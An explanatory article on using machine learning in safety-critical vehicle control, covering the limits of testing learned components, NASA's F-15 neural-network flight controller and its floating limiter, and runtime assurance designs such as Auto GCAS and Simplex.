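# Machine learning in safety-critical vehicle control: when to avoid it, and how to detect and contain unpredictable outputs

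## What a learned component does in a control loop, and why its errors are hard to rule out

Cars, aircraft and drones use software to help them steer, brake and hold their course. Engineers call this software safety-critical when a wrong output could injure or kill someone. For decades, they have built safety-critical software by specifying in writing what it must do, writing code that does it, and having other people check the code against the specification. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs fit the examples. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from this kind of training. Some learned components now steer or brake a vehicle, or feed the controller that does. Engineers therefore need to decide when to keep such a component out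 of vehicle control and, when they do use one, how to detect its bad outputs and make them harmless.

Cruise control is a familiar example of a control loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a learned component would join. The driver sets a speed, and a sensor measures how fast the car is going. A small program compares the two and works out how far to open the throttle, the engine responds, and the sensor measures again. When the car slows on a hill, the difference grows and the program opens the throttle further, even though it contains nothing about hills. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from an online textbook on feedback, explains that a loop can correct for things its designers did not know, but that a badly designed one becomes unstable and any loop carries sensor noise into the motion of the machine. The last point matters most for learning, because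 a mistake in the loop, unlike a photo-sorting program's wrong label, moves the car and so affects the next measurement.

Adaptive cruise control also keeps a distance from the car in front, so it needs a way to detect that car, which a learned component can provide. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such a loop by modelling the perception network's errors rather than the network itself. They designed a controller that stays stable and performs acceptably despite misdetections and noisy measurements. This guarantee is only as reliable as the error model behind it, and a trustworthy error model is hard to get.

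### Where learning can sit

A self-driving car divides its work into stages. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report for the US National Academies, reproduces a typical architecture. In it, eight computer-vision components interpret the sensor data, further modules merge their results and locate the car, planning modules choose a path, and a control module turns the path into commands. Engineers can use a trained model for almost any of these stages. They can also use learning to adjust a conventional controller, beforehand or while the vehicle is moving.

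| Place | What the learned component produces | What stands between that output and the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Types and positions of objects, the vehicle's own location | Later stages, all working from the same perceived scene |
| Prediction | Likely paths of other road users or aircraft | A planner, which can leave extra room |
| Planning | A path or manoeuvre for the next few seconds | The controller, and a check for collisions if the designers included one |
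| Direct control | Steering, throttle, brake or control-surface commands | Nothing, unless the designers add a check |
| Online adaptation | Changes to the control law during operation | Nothing, unless the designers add limits |
| Offline tuning | Settings for a conventional controller | Analysis and testing before first use |

Direct control and online adaptation are the two uses in which a learned output reaches the vehicle with no later check by default. Online adaptation also keeps changing the controller, so after an hour of use it differs slightly from the one the engineers tested. Offline tuning is the least risky use because learning finishes before the vehicle moves. The vehicle then runs an ordinary controller with a few parameters set by learning, and engineers can analyze it with all the usual methods.

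The stages that follow perception protect against its errors much less than they appear to. If the network misses a pedestrian, the planner computes a path as if the road were empty, and a collision check that uses the same scene will pass that path. Only an independent measurement, such as a radar echo, can reveal the error. For missed objects, then, learned perception belongs with the places in the control loop where a learned component's output goes unchecked. If the network detects an object that isn't there, the car brakes unnecessarily, which is also a hazard, though usually a smaller one and easier to notice.

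### The case for letting it in

A programmer can specify that a valve must open at a certain pressure, but nobody has managed to write an equivalent rule, in terms of pixels, for recognizing a person half hidden behind a van in the rain. The National Academies committee remarks that it is unclear how to specify that an image contains a car. Before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), programmers designed by hand the visual features that a recognition program looked for. The committee reports that deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, from 26 percent to less than 3 percent. Predicting what a cyclist will do next is similarly hard to specify, because it depends on social convention as well as physics. The committee calls machine learning indispensable in the automotive industry today (finding 2-4), and for perception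 that seems hard to dispute.

The argument for learning is weaker in control, because engineers can usually derive a conventional control law from a mathematical model of the vehicle, and this works well where the model is good. Learning has more to offer where the model is poor, as with strongly nonlinear machines or an aircraft that has lost part of a wing and no longer flies the way its designers modelled it. A learned controller can also perform better. The committee describes a racing drone whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to pursue a reward. It improved on earlier control methods and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. In a race, that gain justifies using a controller that nobody can fully analyse, but it may not in other uses.

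### The case against

The National Academies found (Finding 3-1) that components built with machine learning have significant error rates because sensors capture only part of the environment and because the components are statistical by nature. The first reason applies to any algorithm and any human driver, since none of them can see a child behind a parked van. The second is specific to machine learning and has several parts.

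One reason a learned component's errors are hard to rule out is that its training data serve as its specification. Where an ordinary component has a written statement of its function, a learned one has a set of examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible camera image in combination with every possible laser scan. The component can also learn the wrong thing from its examples. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

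Between the examples, safety rests on an assumption of smoothness: that an input lying between two training inputs will get an output lying between theirs. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who served on the committee, has suggested how one might test this. In the lecture slides *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) he takes two neighbouring training inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a learned function f, and looks for the largest value of

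| f(αx₁ + (1−α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1−α)f(x₂)] |

as α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the network's output at a point between the two examples; the bracket is what a straight line between its outputs would give. If the largest difference is small, the function behaves well in between. With one input variable this is easy. With images it is not, since a half-and-half mixture of two photographs is a double exposure and not a street scene. Dietterich therefore wants to interpolate between descriptions of situations, and he warns that the existing methods may not scale. He offered the idea as a thesis topic, which gives a fair impression of how open the problem was in April 2025.

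Training can also sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, because a training algorithm normally minimises the average error over all its examples. If one kind of scene makes up one example in ten thousand, a network that gets every such scene wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, and it may gain more than that on ordinary scenes. According to finding 3-8, this is why current components fall short of safety-critical standards: their statistical assumptions "discount rare events" and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. The committee wants components that hold a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and traffic for which engineers designed the system. It favours a catalogue of scenarios with a separate accuracy target for each, which should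 help with the listed scenarios but not necessarily with others.

Searching for bad cases automatically also helps, up to a point. Dietterich's slides report an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023), who altered the paths of other vehicles in simulated traffic to cause as much trouble as possible for a driving system. Collisions rose by 376 percent. After one round of retraining on these cases, the system still collided in 17.7 percent of the runs. The situations were deliberately much harder than normal driving, and further rounds of retraining might have lowered the figure.

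Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component trained on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies give three causes. The training data may include few examples from parts of the operational design domain where the vehicle later drives. The data may come from a simulator that differs from the world. Or situations that were rare in training may become common in use. Machine learning's statistical guarantees offer little protection here because they apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich notes that the error can be arbitrarily large if operation concentrates on a poorly covered region. For an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, the output has no statistical support. Even a small shift can hurt performance, as when the human champions easily beat the racing drone after a small change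 to the track.

Control loops make this worse because the component's outputs affect its next inputs. A steering network trained on recordings of good drivers has few training images from the edge of the lane, so it may err more there. Even a small error moves the car towards that edge.

Finally, a small change in input can produce a large change in output. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that a network classified correctly until researchers altered many of its pixels, each too slightly for a person to notice. The network then classified it as an ostrich. Because an image has so many pixels, tiny changes to each can add up to a shift large enough to cross the network's boundary between two classes. In 2018 researchers got a similar result with physical objects, using stickers that made a network classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

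These demonstrations are only indirect evidence about accidents, because somebody designed the changes to do harm, and ordinary rain or dirt will seldom produce the same pattern. But they do show that a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about the next. Engineers can rely on one test of a beam to cover a whole range of loads, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that digital systems in general do not allow this inference, because their failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from an excess of some identifiable stress.

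### Unpredictable does not mean random

When engineers call a neural network unpredictable, they usually mean that they don't know which inputs it will get wrong, not that its outputs are random. Its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the same input gives the same output. The errors are all present at release, but nobody has a list of the inputs that cause them. Engineers can't find those inputs by reading the parameters, because a large network has millions or billions of parameters. Methods for proving properties of networks exist, but according to the National Academies, they only handle networks orders of magnitude smaller than current perception models.

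Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, drew the same distinction for conventional programs. Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and the resulting failures look random only because the environment supplies inputs in an unpredictable order. A failure rate therefore describes a component in a particular environment, and the same network can have quite different rates on a dry motorway and in a snowy town.

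Redundancy, the standard remedy for unreliable hardware, is less effective against the errors of a learned network. Two copies of a network protect against a burnt-out chip, but not against the network's own errors, since both copies make the same error on the same image. Separately developed versions do better, but they can still fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, so that a failure of one version makes a failure of the next more likely. Two networks that learned from overlapping data probably share gaps as well, so multiplying their error rates would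 probably underestimate how often both fail.

### How long a test would have to run

If nobody can find the errors by inspection, the obvious alternative is to run the system for a long time and count failures. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, one can reject at 95 percent confidence every rate that would have made such a run less than 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T.

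Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil transport aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds because, as they note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

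Other calculations also show that testing alone is an impractical way to confirm very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. Littlewood and Strigini found that someone with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failure.

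Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system in which total running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent errors show up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Every fix may also introduce a new fault, so some of the confidence gained from earlier testing has to be re-established. This is a problem for learned components because retraining on newly discovered cases is the main way to improve them, and it can also change the network's behaviour on old cases.

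In theory, it is easier to show that cars meet a safety target than that aircraft do. Dietterich uses one death in 100 million hours as an illustrative target for a lorry on a motorway, and by the same rule, showing that it has been met takes 300 million hours without a death. A million vehicles driving an hour a day would cover that in ten months. But those hours come after release, with the public as test subjects, and they count as a single test only while the software and the conditions stay roughly the same.

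Simulation can supply test hours faster. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still stood. They accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and the means of judging whether an answer was right. They also rejected a single numerical limit for all systems, because a few lines of code in a reactor protection system are very different from an air traffic control system.

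The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, which airliners have used for decades. Regulators approved that software based instead on written requirements, reviews, and tests that engineers could trace back to the requirements. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this practice because following good procedure does not establish a failure rate. A learned component is even harder to justify, because it has the same limit on testing and lacks the written specification on which most of the other evidence depends.

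Learned components fall short of the reliability that safety engineers want, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports remarks by George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, contrasting the 95 or 97 percent accuracy that satisfies machine learning researchers with the error rates of 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers want. These figures aren't directly comparable, because accuracy is measured per picture and the safety target, in aviation, is measured in failures per hour. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect her in the next, a tenth of a second later, but successive frames look alike, so a network that misses her once is likely to miss her again. The National Academies' judgement that the gap is "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone" still seems right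 for today's large perception networks.

The remaining option is to design the vehicle to tolerate the errors. The usual design, called runtime assurance, has three parts. A capable but unproven primary controller normally drives or flies the vehicle. A runtime monitor checks that controller's inputs, its outputs or the state of the vehicle. When the monitor detects that the vehicle is about to leave safe limits, a backup controller takes over, one simple enough for engineers to verify by established means. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that this design separates safety from performance. Designers can make the primary controller as ambitious as they like, because they must prove the safety of the monitor and the backup instead. But the monitor needs to know where the vehicle is and what surrounds it to tell whether the vehicle is still in its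 safe set, the states from which the backup controller can avoid every forbidden state. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) counts learned vision systems among the components that challenge this approach, because they are so hard to verify. If the monitor relies on the same network as the primary controller to detect what is on the road, it will miss any pedestrian that the network misses.

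## NASA's F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight

In 2006 NASA tested an F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept adjusting the controller during flight. The Intelligent Flight Control System project, at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California, aimed to restore good handling after a control surface jammed or broke. Badly damaged aircraft had landed safely before, but in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues attribute most of those landings to very skilled and very lucky pilots. They hoped that a controller able to adjust to the damage would reduce the need for such skill and luck.

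The main test involved the stabilators, the two horizontal surfaces at the tail. They move together to pitch the nose up or down, and in opposite directions to help the aircraft roll. If one jams, pulling the stick back produces only half the expected pitching force and also rolls the aircraft. To simulate a jam, software froze the left stabilator at its trim position, the one it held in steady flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The controller received no information about which surface had failed or how badly, so it had to respond using only the aircraft's motion.

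### From the stick to the control surfaces

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the controller as having four parts. The pilot's stick movement first enters a reference model, a short set of equations for an aircraft that handles well. The model calculates the rotation rate and acceleration that such an aircraft would have at that moment.

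Dynamic inversion then works out which surface positions would produce that acceleration. It uses a simplified model of the real aircraft, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the aircraft's state (its rotation rates, for example), ẋ is the rate at which that state changes, and u is the set of surface positions. The matrix A describes how the aircraft moves by itself, and B describes the effect of the surfaces. Solving for u gives

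u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax)

where ẋ_c is the commanded acceleration. After a jam, B is wrong, because it still includes the full effect of a surface that no longer moves.

Error feedback corrects part of the resulting mistake. If xₑ is the difference between the aircraft's rotation rate and the reference model's, the feedback command is

U_dd = K_p xₑ + K_i ∫xₑ dt + K_d ẋₑ

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and the constants K set their strength. This conventional control copes with moderate damage without learning.

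The neural network adds a further correction, U_ad = WᵀBₐ, where Bₐ is a list of inputs and W is a list of weights, so each correction is a weighted sum. The diagrams in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) show only 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw, and engineers on the ground could watch all of them on a screen. Unlike perception models, which are hard to analyse because of their size, this network was difficult to analyse because its weights depended on how the pilot had been flying since the failure.

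### The learning rule and its proof

The weights changed according to the adaptation law

Ẇ = −G (Z Bₐ + L |Z| W)

Ẇ is the rate at which the weights change, and G, the adaptation gain, scales that rate. Z is the learning signal, computed from the same three kinds of error as the feedback command but with its own constants. When Z is zero, learning stops. The first term in the bracket changes each weight in the direction that counteracts the error, and changes it most when the error and that weight's input are both large. The second term, which contains the constant L, pulls every weight back towards zero, and pulls harder on larger weights. With a steady error, the two terms balance when a weight reaches the size of its input divided by L, so a larger L keeps the weights smaller.

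The computer applied this rule 80 times a second. The designers added a dead zone so that the network ignored errors below a threshold and did not keep adapting to the small errors of a healthy aircraft. They flew a simulated aircraft with no failures through moderately aggressive manoeuvres and set the thresholds at 120 percent of the errors they observed. They also put fixed limits on the weights.

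NASA had good reason to want a proof that such a controller was stable. Research on adaptive control began in the early 1950s. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, says it diminished after the crash of the X-15 rocket plane. The F-15 controller came with a Lyapunov proof that its tracking error and weights would stay bounded. Such a proof defines a positive quantity, rather like an energy, that grows with the tracking error and the error in the weights. If that quantity must fall whenever it is above some level, neither error can grow without limit.

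A bounded error can still be large. An aircraft that rocks from side to side indefinitely has a bounded error, but its pilot may be unable to land it. A bounded error also doesn't mean that the network's weights settle. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports flights with a different simulated failure, in which the software changed the response of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, to make the aircraft less stable. At one severe setting, the network raised the phase margin, the extra lag that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, from 17 to 46 degrees. But the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred. When he repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, one weight reached its limit, and the continued learning reduced the margin against high-frequency oscillation. The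 learning rule did not measure stability margin, so it would not respond to the loss until oscillations began.

The proof also covers only the equations, not the computer that runs them. The F-15's flight control system had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single research computer, with no duplicate to compare it with. A fault in that computer could send any command to the controls.

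### A command stuck at its limit

The engineers most feared a hardover, a command that runs rapidly to its limit and stays there. Whatever its cause, a hardover could overload the airframe within a second or two. The test pilots would accept a disturbance of at most 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways when the network disengaged (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). The engineers also wanted to keep structural loads below 80 percent of the design limit.

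Their first runtime monitor compared the aircraft's state with fixed limits on quantities such as angle of attack, rotation rates and acceleration. If any of them went out of range, the monitor disengaged the network and returned control to the conventional flight software, which served as the backup controller. Larson and colleagues tested it in simulation with a nose-up hardover. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the nose was already swinging up, and the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a second simulation, with a hardover in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit and the monitor did not trip.

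Lower limits would have tripped earlier but also ruled out ordinary hard manoeuvres. Another option could be to predict where the aircraft is heading and switch before it gets there, as the AI-flown F-16 illustrates. The F-15 engineers chose to check the network's command, because errors appear there before they affect the aircraft.

A fixed cap on the command would have defeated the purpose of the network, because a jammed surface can require a large permanent correction. In the flight data from Bomben and colleagues, freezing the left stabilator 4 degrees from trim required moving the right one by 3 degrees and each aileron by more than 5.5 degrees to keep the aircraft level. But such a correction can build up slowly, and the quick corrections that a pilot needs are mostly small. The floating limiter relies on the difference between these corrections and a hardover, which is both large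 and quick.

### The floating limiter

The floating limiter puts a window around the network's command and lets the window move only slowly. Inside it, the command can change as fast as it likes. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, a West Virginia University report for the project, give the window's upper edge at time step n as

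UB(n) = min{ s(n) + Δ, UB(n−1) + R·δt }

where s(n) is the network's command, Δ the distance from the command to the edge of the window, R the maximum drift rate and δt the length of a step. However fast the command rises, the upper edge can rise only at the rate R. The lower edge works the same way in the other direction.

If the command reaches an edge of the window, the limiter holds it there and a persistence counter starts. The network also receives a signal to stop learning, because the limiter is now blocking part of the correction and the remaining error would otherwise cause the network to increase its weights. The counter resets if the command leaves the edge quickly; otherwise, the aircraft reverts to its conventional control software. A separate range limit catches a command that drifts slowly to an extreme value, since the window would move with it.

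Before any simulated failure, the pitch settings in Larson and colleagues were a Δ of 52 degrees per second squared, a drift rate of 1 degree per second cubed, and a counter time of a tenth of a second. A sudden hardover could therefore add only about 52 degrees per second squared for about a tenth of a second, enough to change the pitch rate by roughly 5 degrees per second. The floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g in the same simulation that had reached 10.5 g.

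The engineers then inserted hardovers at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, which gave 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. In one example with a jammed stabilator, the acceleration peaked at 8.5 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it. With a canard failure, loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 percent of the design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80 percent with it. The limiter protects against sudden or extreme commands whatever their cause, including bad learning, a software bug or a broken processor, but it would let through a wrong command that is moderate.

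### The price of the limiter

In a few simulations of the largest stabilator and canard failures, the limiter tripped when nothing was wrong with the network, sometimes within a few time steps of engagement. A large failure calls for a large, quick correction, which at first resembles a hardover, so the limiter was most likely to remove the network when the aircraft most needed it. Larson and colleagues avoided these false alarms by replacing the preprogrammed stick movements with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for some of the damage himself. Bomben and colleagues report that in flight the limiter caused no needless trips during normal flying and a few disengagements during aggressive flying.

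A more serious limitation is that the engineers matched the limiter's settings to the failure. They used a tight window before the failure and faster drift rates afterwards, with values that depended on which surface had failed and by how much. The flight computer could select these values because it had created the failure. The flights did not test what happens when the computer lacks this information, as it would after real damage. An emergency system would then need either a reliable way to diagnose the damage or one compromise setting, with more false alarms or weaker protection.

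Napolitano and colleagues first considered monitoring 36 signals, drawn from the tracking errors and from the network's outputs and weights. They found none redundant, because any one could be the first to reveal a problem. In one simulated failure, the problem showed up in the network's output but not in the sum of its weights, and in another the reverse was true. They still cut the list to six, three tracking errors and three network outputs, because the monitor also had to be validated and more signals would make it more complex. Tighter settings could recover some of the lost detection speed but would cause more false alarms.

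The project also tried to run a model of the structural loads on board, so that a monitor could check directly whether the loads might break the aircraft. The model needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway, since the team had to keep adjusting its limits after comparing them with flight data.

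### Error bars on the network's output

A limiter reacts to the size and speed of a command. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes a tool meant to measure how far the command can be trusted. The tool uses a Bayesian method to calculate a range of plausible weights from the network's recent training data, and from these a range of plausible outputs. If the method's assumptions hold, including normally distributed errors, the correct value lies within the output range with 95 percent probability.

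In simulation, the bars stayed fairly narrow while the aircraft was working normally and became much wider after a control surface jammed. In a case close to the limit of stability, the network's output oscillated widely and the bars were very wide. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested the tool on a canard failure in Dryden's F-15 simulator. The bars widened sharply when the canard failed and narrowed again as the network adapted during the pilot's next stick movements.

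Wide bars thus meant that the network had not yet settled on a correction. This can happen because the aircraft is about to become uncontrollable or because learning has only just started, and the two may look the same at first. A rule that disengaged the network whenever the bars were wide would often do so just after a failure, before the network could help. How long the bars stay wide is probably a better warning than their width at one moment, but neither paper gives a threshold for disengaging the network. Narrow bars are also limited evidence, because they are based on recent data and the next manoeuvre may be different. The same idea is harder to apply to networks that interpret images, as work on drone landing shows.

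### What the pilots found

Two pilots tested the stabilator failures at 20,000 feet and three quarters of the speed of sound. In one task they held a precise position beside another aircraft. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Without a failure, both rated fine tracking in this task a 2. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings with a failure:

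| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network generally improved the pitch response. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish and more like the undamaged one, and the flight data showed the same improvement. The network also reduced the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands by about 30 percent near the frequency that mattered most. But Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll in two of his three tests. In such an oscillation, the aircraft responds so late or so unexpectedly that the pilot's corrections add to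 the motion they are meant to stop.

The network was small enough for Bosworth and Williams-Hayes to trace the problem to particular weights. One weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch correction, had grown in flight and distorted the roll response. In a mathematical model of the aircraft, increasing another weight, in the roll network, removed the distortion. That weight had barely changed in flight because the roll errors, even during the oscillation, were too small to get past the dead zone. The designers had added the dead zone to prevent needless learning, but it also blocked this useful change. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to harmless errors.

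The pilots were also learning to compensate for the failures. Pilot A's rating for the first failure improved from 5 to 3 between flights, with the network off both times. While flying in formation, he had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. His adaptation made it harder to judge the network's contribution. It may also have influenced the network's learning, since diagonal movements make pitch and roll errors occur together.

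Bomben and colleagues report the oscillation tendency in pitch instead of roll, probably because their account also covers a different task, in which the pilots tracked a turning aircraft through a gun sight at 3 g. In that test, Pilot B's ratings for oscillation became worse in pitch but not in roll. With two pilots and a few flights, the ratings cannot establish how often either problem would occur, but they do show that a controller with a stability proof could make a damaged aircraft harder to fly.

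### The redesign and what followed

Burken and colleagues found a deeper fault in the choice of network inputs. One input included the output of the error feedback, which came from the same error as the learning signal. The input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction, much like turning up the feedback gain. Commands from the network also took four or five time steps, about 50 to 60 milliseconds, to reach the flight computer. The high gain and the delay together caused oscillation, which produced more error and made the weight grow further.

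The redesigned network did not use the feedback output as an input. It also learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres, used one simple dead zone for each axis and let unused weights decay. In a test of rolling from one bank angle to another with a stabilator jammed at trim, the largest roll-rate error was about 7 degrees per second, compared with about 14 without a network. The average rating for fine tracking in formation flight, where lower is better, was 4 without a network, 5 with the 2006 network and 3 with the redesign. These results suggest that learning in flight could work, at least for the failures the team had studied.

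It is less clear whether the approach would work for a failure that nobody had studied. Bomben and colleagues admitted that the 2006 system had needed a lot of tuning, which contradicted its promise of coping with unforeseen failures. The redesign removed some of that tuning, but its designers could learn from the earlier flights.

NASA later completed tests of adaptive control on a full-size F-18, which Pavlock, Larson and Less describe in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*. Other researchers changed the mathematics, using a method called L1 adaptive control. According to *Verifiable Adaptive Control Solutions for Flight Control Applications*, this method guarantees a limit on the temporary disturbance during adaptation and a tolerance for time delay that does not shrink to zero when adaptation is fast. Both guarantees address weaknesses that the F-15 flights had exposed.

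Certification remained an obstacle because civil aviation rules assume that engineers can specify and verify a system's behaviour before it enters service, which is difficult when the system keeps changing. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues, who propose L1 control as a way to close some of the gaps, note that engineers still lack analysis methods for nonlinear systems comparable to those for linear systems. Freezing the weights before flight avoids the difficulty of verifying a changing system, but the system can then no longer adapt to new damage.

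## An AI-flown F-16 and the mathematics of taking control back

The first monitor on NASA's F-15 acted only when the aircraft reached a limit, which was too late in simulation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014, instead continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

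In May 2016 Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recounts, he lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, the system rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system used the jet's motion and a map of the terrain, not the pilot's condition, so it would have worked equally well with a distracted pilot or a neural network at the controls.

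The designers worried a great deal about false alarms, and ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study of how late the system could wait, pilots dived at the ground and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could work. Waiting that long keeps false alarms rare, but it leaves little room for errors in the map or the measured position.

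### The Simplex design

The primary controller in that F-16 was human, but the same arrangement can also restrain a software controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea in the 1990s under the name Simplex, and Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Simplex is an early form of runtime assurance in which engineers verify both the backup controller and the decision logic that switches to it.

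*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that the safety proof gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. They could retrain a network every week, or let it learn in flight as the F-15's did, and the proof would still apply. The tutorial also cautions that runtime assurance should not replace all confidence in the primary controller, since a controller that keeps running into its limits may be safe but will get little done.

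### Which states are safe

The vehicle's state x is a list of numbers such as position and speed. Designers write each safety rule as a function φ(x) that is zero or positive when the vehicle obeys the rule. The constraint set contains every state that obeys all the rules at that moment. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, φ is the remaining distance.

The safe set is smaller than the constraint set. It contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle within the constraint set forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash, so the safe set excludes that state.

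Proving that a vehicle can stay safe for ever is hard, so designers often begin with a backup set, a small group of states in which the vehicle can obviously remain. For a car, these are the states in which it stands still, clear of the obstacle. For an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air, they can be states in which it circles in a clear area. If the backup controller can bring the vehicle into the backup set without breaking a rule on the way, the vehicle is in the safe set.

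Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its backup controller can brake at 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 m

where v is the speed and b the deceleration. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4 metres first. The monitor must therefore act before the obstacle is 37 metres away. In general, with distance d and delay τ, the car is in the safe set as long as

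h = d − v²/(2b) − vτ ≥ 0

The value h is the remaining margin. The formula does not describe the primary controller, which may be a network with a billion parameters or a driver who has fallen asleep.

### When to switch, and when to switch back

With a formula like this one, the monitor can check the margin against a region that engineers computed in advance. At each time step, it calculates the state that the primary controller's next command would produce. If that state is still in the safe region, the monitor passes the command through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The check is quick, but the region is difficult to find for a machine with many state variables, and methods for finding it often produce a region much smaller than the true safe set.

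The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation, as Auto GCAS does. From the predicted next state, the monitor calculates where the backup controller would take the vehicle over the next several seconds. It lets the command through only if the simulated path satisfies every rule and ends in the backup set. This method doesn't need a map of the whole safe set, and it works better in changing surroundings because engineers only have to update the simulation. But small errors in the starting state or the model can grow along the path, so longer simulations are less accurate. Designers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger backup set beforehand. Because the monitor checks the path only at separate points, a vehicle could also in principle break a rule between them.

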